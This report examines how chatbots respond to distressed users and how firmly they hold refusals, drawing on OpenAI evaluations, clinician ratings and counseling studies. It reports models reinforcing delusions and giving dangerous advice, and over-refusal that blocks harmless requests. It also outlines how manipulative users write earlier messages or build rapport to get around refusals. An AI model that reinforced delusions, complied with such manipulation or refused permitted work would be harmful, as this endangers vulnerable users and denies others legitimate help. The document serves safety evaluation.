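The rise from 27% to 92% partly reflects how OpenAI chose the test conversations. It picked ones likely to produce bad replies, which lowers the older model's score, and a new model might score somewhat higher just by making different mistakes. OpenAI also used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the test measures how well the model learned the company's own standard.

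The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check, and they showed a smaller improvement. Part of the difference may be because the clinicians used GPT-4o as the comparison. They also agreed on only 71% to 77% of ratings. If each clinician marked half the replies as undesirable, two of them would agree half the time by chance, and their agreement corrected for chance would be about 0.42 to 0.54. A model can't satisfy every expert when they differ this much about what a good reply is.

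About a month after the announcement, eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reported that the free version of ChatGPT still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice to two outside testers, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, who role-played patients expressing delusions or suicidal thoughts. Role-play by two people can't establish a failure rate, but it can reveal problems that a company's own guides don't cover. However, *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) found that some models did resist reinforcing delusions, and argues that developers should now have to meet that standard.

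Scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* suggest that the more empathetic model did not become easier to talk into prohibited help. Between the August and October versions, the score for avoiding disallowed content rose from 0.720 to 0.800 for nonviolent illicit requests and from 0.782 to 0.834 for violent ones. For extremism, it slipped from 0.933 to 0.925. The update may have included other safety training, so these figures don't show that empathy training strengthened refusals, only that a developer can improve replies to distressed users without weakening refusals overall.

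Another option is to score warmth and firmness separately during training. Suppose a grader gives each reply a warmth score *w* and a firmness score *f*, both from 0 to 1. One reply scores 0.6 on both, and another is as warm as possible but barely holds its limit (*w* = 1, *f* = 0.3). Averaging the scores gives the second reply the higher reward, 0.65 to 0.60. Multiplying them gives the first the higher reward, 0.36 to 0.30, because extra warmth adds little when firmness is low. A developer could also set a minimum firmness and reward warmth only above it. This resembles safe-completion training, which rewards a reply for being helpful only if it is safe.

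Chen and colleagues' counseling models became less persistent after training against confrontation. Separate rewards might have prevented this loss, but the researchers didn't use them.

### Reading a request in the light of earlier messages

A long history can also help a model hold its limits, if the model uses earlier messages to judge what a request means. In May 2026, OpenAI described training ChatGPT to do this within a conversation. It also described a separate model that writes *safety summaries*, short factual notes about messages that suggested a serious risk, for use in later conversations. ChatGPT uses these notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

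Across separate conversations, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within long conversations, the improvements were 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others.

Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell from these percentages how safe the model became. If a 50% improvement means that the share of safe responses grew by half, the starting share was at most 67%, since anything higher would have grown past 100%. A rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% would both be 50% improvements, but the model would still fail in 70% of cases after the first and 10% after the second.

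The 16% improvement for harm to others isn't necessarily the worse result either. A model that went from 80% to 93% would have improved by only 16% because it started out fairly safe. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of test conversations or the margin of error, and it doesn't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the new training.

The company checked the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake could affect later conversations. For example, if a summary recorded a dark joke as a threat, the model might be more cautious the next time without the user knowing why. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

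Context is less useful against a manipulative user. A suicidal person's earlier messages usually make a risky request look more worrying, but someone trying to get around a refusal writes earlier messages to make the request look innocent. A model that reads context better could then be more likely to comply.

A developer could guard against this by letting earlier messages make a model more cautious but never, by themselves, less cautious. OpenAI does something similar for cybersecurity and biology. Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high risk, while specialists who want fewer refusals have to apply for access and prove who they are, however friendly their conversations with the model. If the rule applied to every subject, though, a licensed fireworks operator would get the same cautious answers as everyone else.

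### Choosing a response before writing it

Human counselors also learn to choose what kind of response a client needs. Baldo and colleagues sorted these responses into ten "moves", including asking a question, reflecting or validating, challenging a belief, and teaching a skill. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra partial transcripts of real therapy sessions and had each model write the therapist's next turn.

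The models asked questions far more often than the human therapists, even when the patient had already said enough to move on. They also tended to continue whatever was already happening. A model would carry on with a skills exercise that the human therapist had begun, but it rarely started one itself. When the models ran whole sessions with a simulated patient, GPT asked questions roughly half as often as before, and reflected and validated three times as often.

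The researchers then gave the models the ten moves as tools, so that a model could select a move and write a reply that used it. This roughly halved the average difference between the models' mix of moves and the therapists', with no further training. In 63% of turns, at least one of a model's four tries matched the move that most of the psychologists had identified, up from 55% without the tools. Putting the same list of moves in the model's instructions had little effect. Perhaps selecting a tool commits a model to a particular kind of response, while it can read a list and carry on as before.

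This made the models more like therapists, but not clearly firmer. They asked fewer questions, but mostly reflected and validated more instead. The psychologists labeled only about 2% of the moves as challenges and often disagreed about which turns were challenges, so the study can't show whether the tools made the models better at challenging. Baldo and colleagues also didn't measure whether patients would benefit, and they excluded crises.

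The ten moves do not include declining a request. Researchers could add that move and test whether a model that selects it before replying holds its limit more reliably. When a reply opens with several sympathetic sentences, agreement may be the most natural continuation, and choosing to decline beforehand might prevent that.

### What does caution cost?

Signs of serious distress are rare, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. Of every 100,000 messages, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct. If the model responded to every alarm with a refusal and a hotline number, almost no one who got that response would have needed it.

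Stronger refusals can also block ordinary requests. OpenAI reports that in SecureBio's biology tests, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI also acknowledges that some of the high scores on jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Luna, its smallest GPT-6 model, may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

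Safety summaries also reduce privacy, because they require a company to keep notes on some of the most personal things its users write. OpenAI also has people read some conversations. In August 2025, it said that a small team reviews the chats of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and may refer an imminent threat to the police. It wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a gentler alternative that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. This leaves the choice with users, but it can't help those who haven't named anyone.

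Refusals can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that someone who has confided in a chatbot may experience a sudden refusal as rejection, feel ashamed, and become less willing to seek help elsewhere. They compare such a refusal to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbids. A therapist who intervenes in a crisis may override the client's wishes, but explains why and stays involved.

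Their evidence for this harm is thin, consisting mainly of an anonymous social media post, users' comments from earlier research, and an analogy with what psychologists know about attachment and therapy. It's also hard to separate the effect of the refusal from the distress that led to it. But the concern fits what the counselors in Iftikhar and colleagues' study saw when a model turned away a lonely client without offering crisis resources.

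Ni and Yang propose a *Compassionate Completion Standard*, under which a model would explain its limits before a crisis arises. When it reached a limit, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the limit in plain language and make clear that the user had done nothing wrong. It would then offer a choice of safe next steps, such as drafting a message to a friend, and leave the user free to come back. The standard covers how to decline, so a model could combine it with safe completion, which determines which part of a request to decline.

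Ni and Yang acknowledge that nobody has tested the standard, and they call for randomized trials. They also warn that it could prolong a dangerous conversation, which would give the model more chances to fail. In one of their sample lines, the model tells the user that its safety rules "might limit this topic" and asks how that feels to hear. This wording could make the limit sound negotiable, so a kind explanation of a fixed limit would be safer.

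### Which remedies have faced a manipulative user?

The trained models have had the most testing of this kind. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's system card, simulated users adapt to the model's replies and try to draw out bad ones over long conversations. OpenAI reports the percentage of the model's messages that didn't break OpenAI's policies. The last row comes from a separate set of difficult conversations, in which OpenAI scores only the final reply.

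| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, simulated user | 99.1 | 98.1 | 97.7 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated user | 98.9 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Self-harm, simulated user | 96.7 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| Self-harm, final reply only | 93.7 | 93.4 | 93.2 |

In tests with a simulated user, 9.9% of Sol's messages about self-harm broke the rules, three times the earlier model's 3.3%. The test of final replies showed almost no change, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the decline. If failures were independent, the chance of getting through ten replies without one would fall from about 71% to 35%, but real failures probably cluster in certain conversations.

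OpenAI didn't see more bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. It reported that the later GPT-6 Sol and Luna performed about the same as their GPT-5.6 counterparts on these tests. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also lists a separate evaluation called MentalHealthBench.

Bad replies are much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. An automatic grader found disallowed mental-health replies in about 0.02% of turns, compared with 0.03% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 had written all the earlier replies, so the test can't detect conversations that GPT-5.6 would have led in a bad direction.

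OpenAI found that Astra refused unsafe help 98.3% of the time on a fixed set of attack prompts about severe violence, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 48.3% of the time. The gap overstates the progress because attack programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from a program that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognize familiar attacks. Astra also improved against attackers that adapt over several turns, though OpenAI doesn't report whether any of these attackers tried to build rapport.

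Two other remedies have been tested against deliberate pressure. Anthropic's standing instructions greatly improved Fable 5.1's results with simulated users who steered the conversation toward harm, and activation capping roughly halved the success of role-play attacks on open models. OpenAI tested its safety summaries on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, but it doesn't mention users who tried to mislead the model about their intentions. Baldo and colleagues didn't test their counseling moves against manipulation.

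OpenAI's tests with distressed users and its jailbreak tests may also miss people who confide in the model and then ask for prohibited help, such as someone who talks for an hour about a dying parent and then asks for a forged signature on the will. The simulated users in the first set of tests try to get bad replies about mental health, self-harm or reliance on the model. The attackers in the second set want prohibited help but may never confide in the model.
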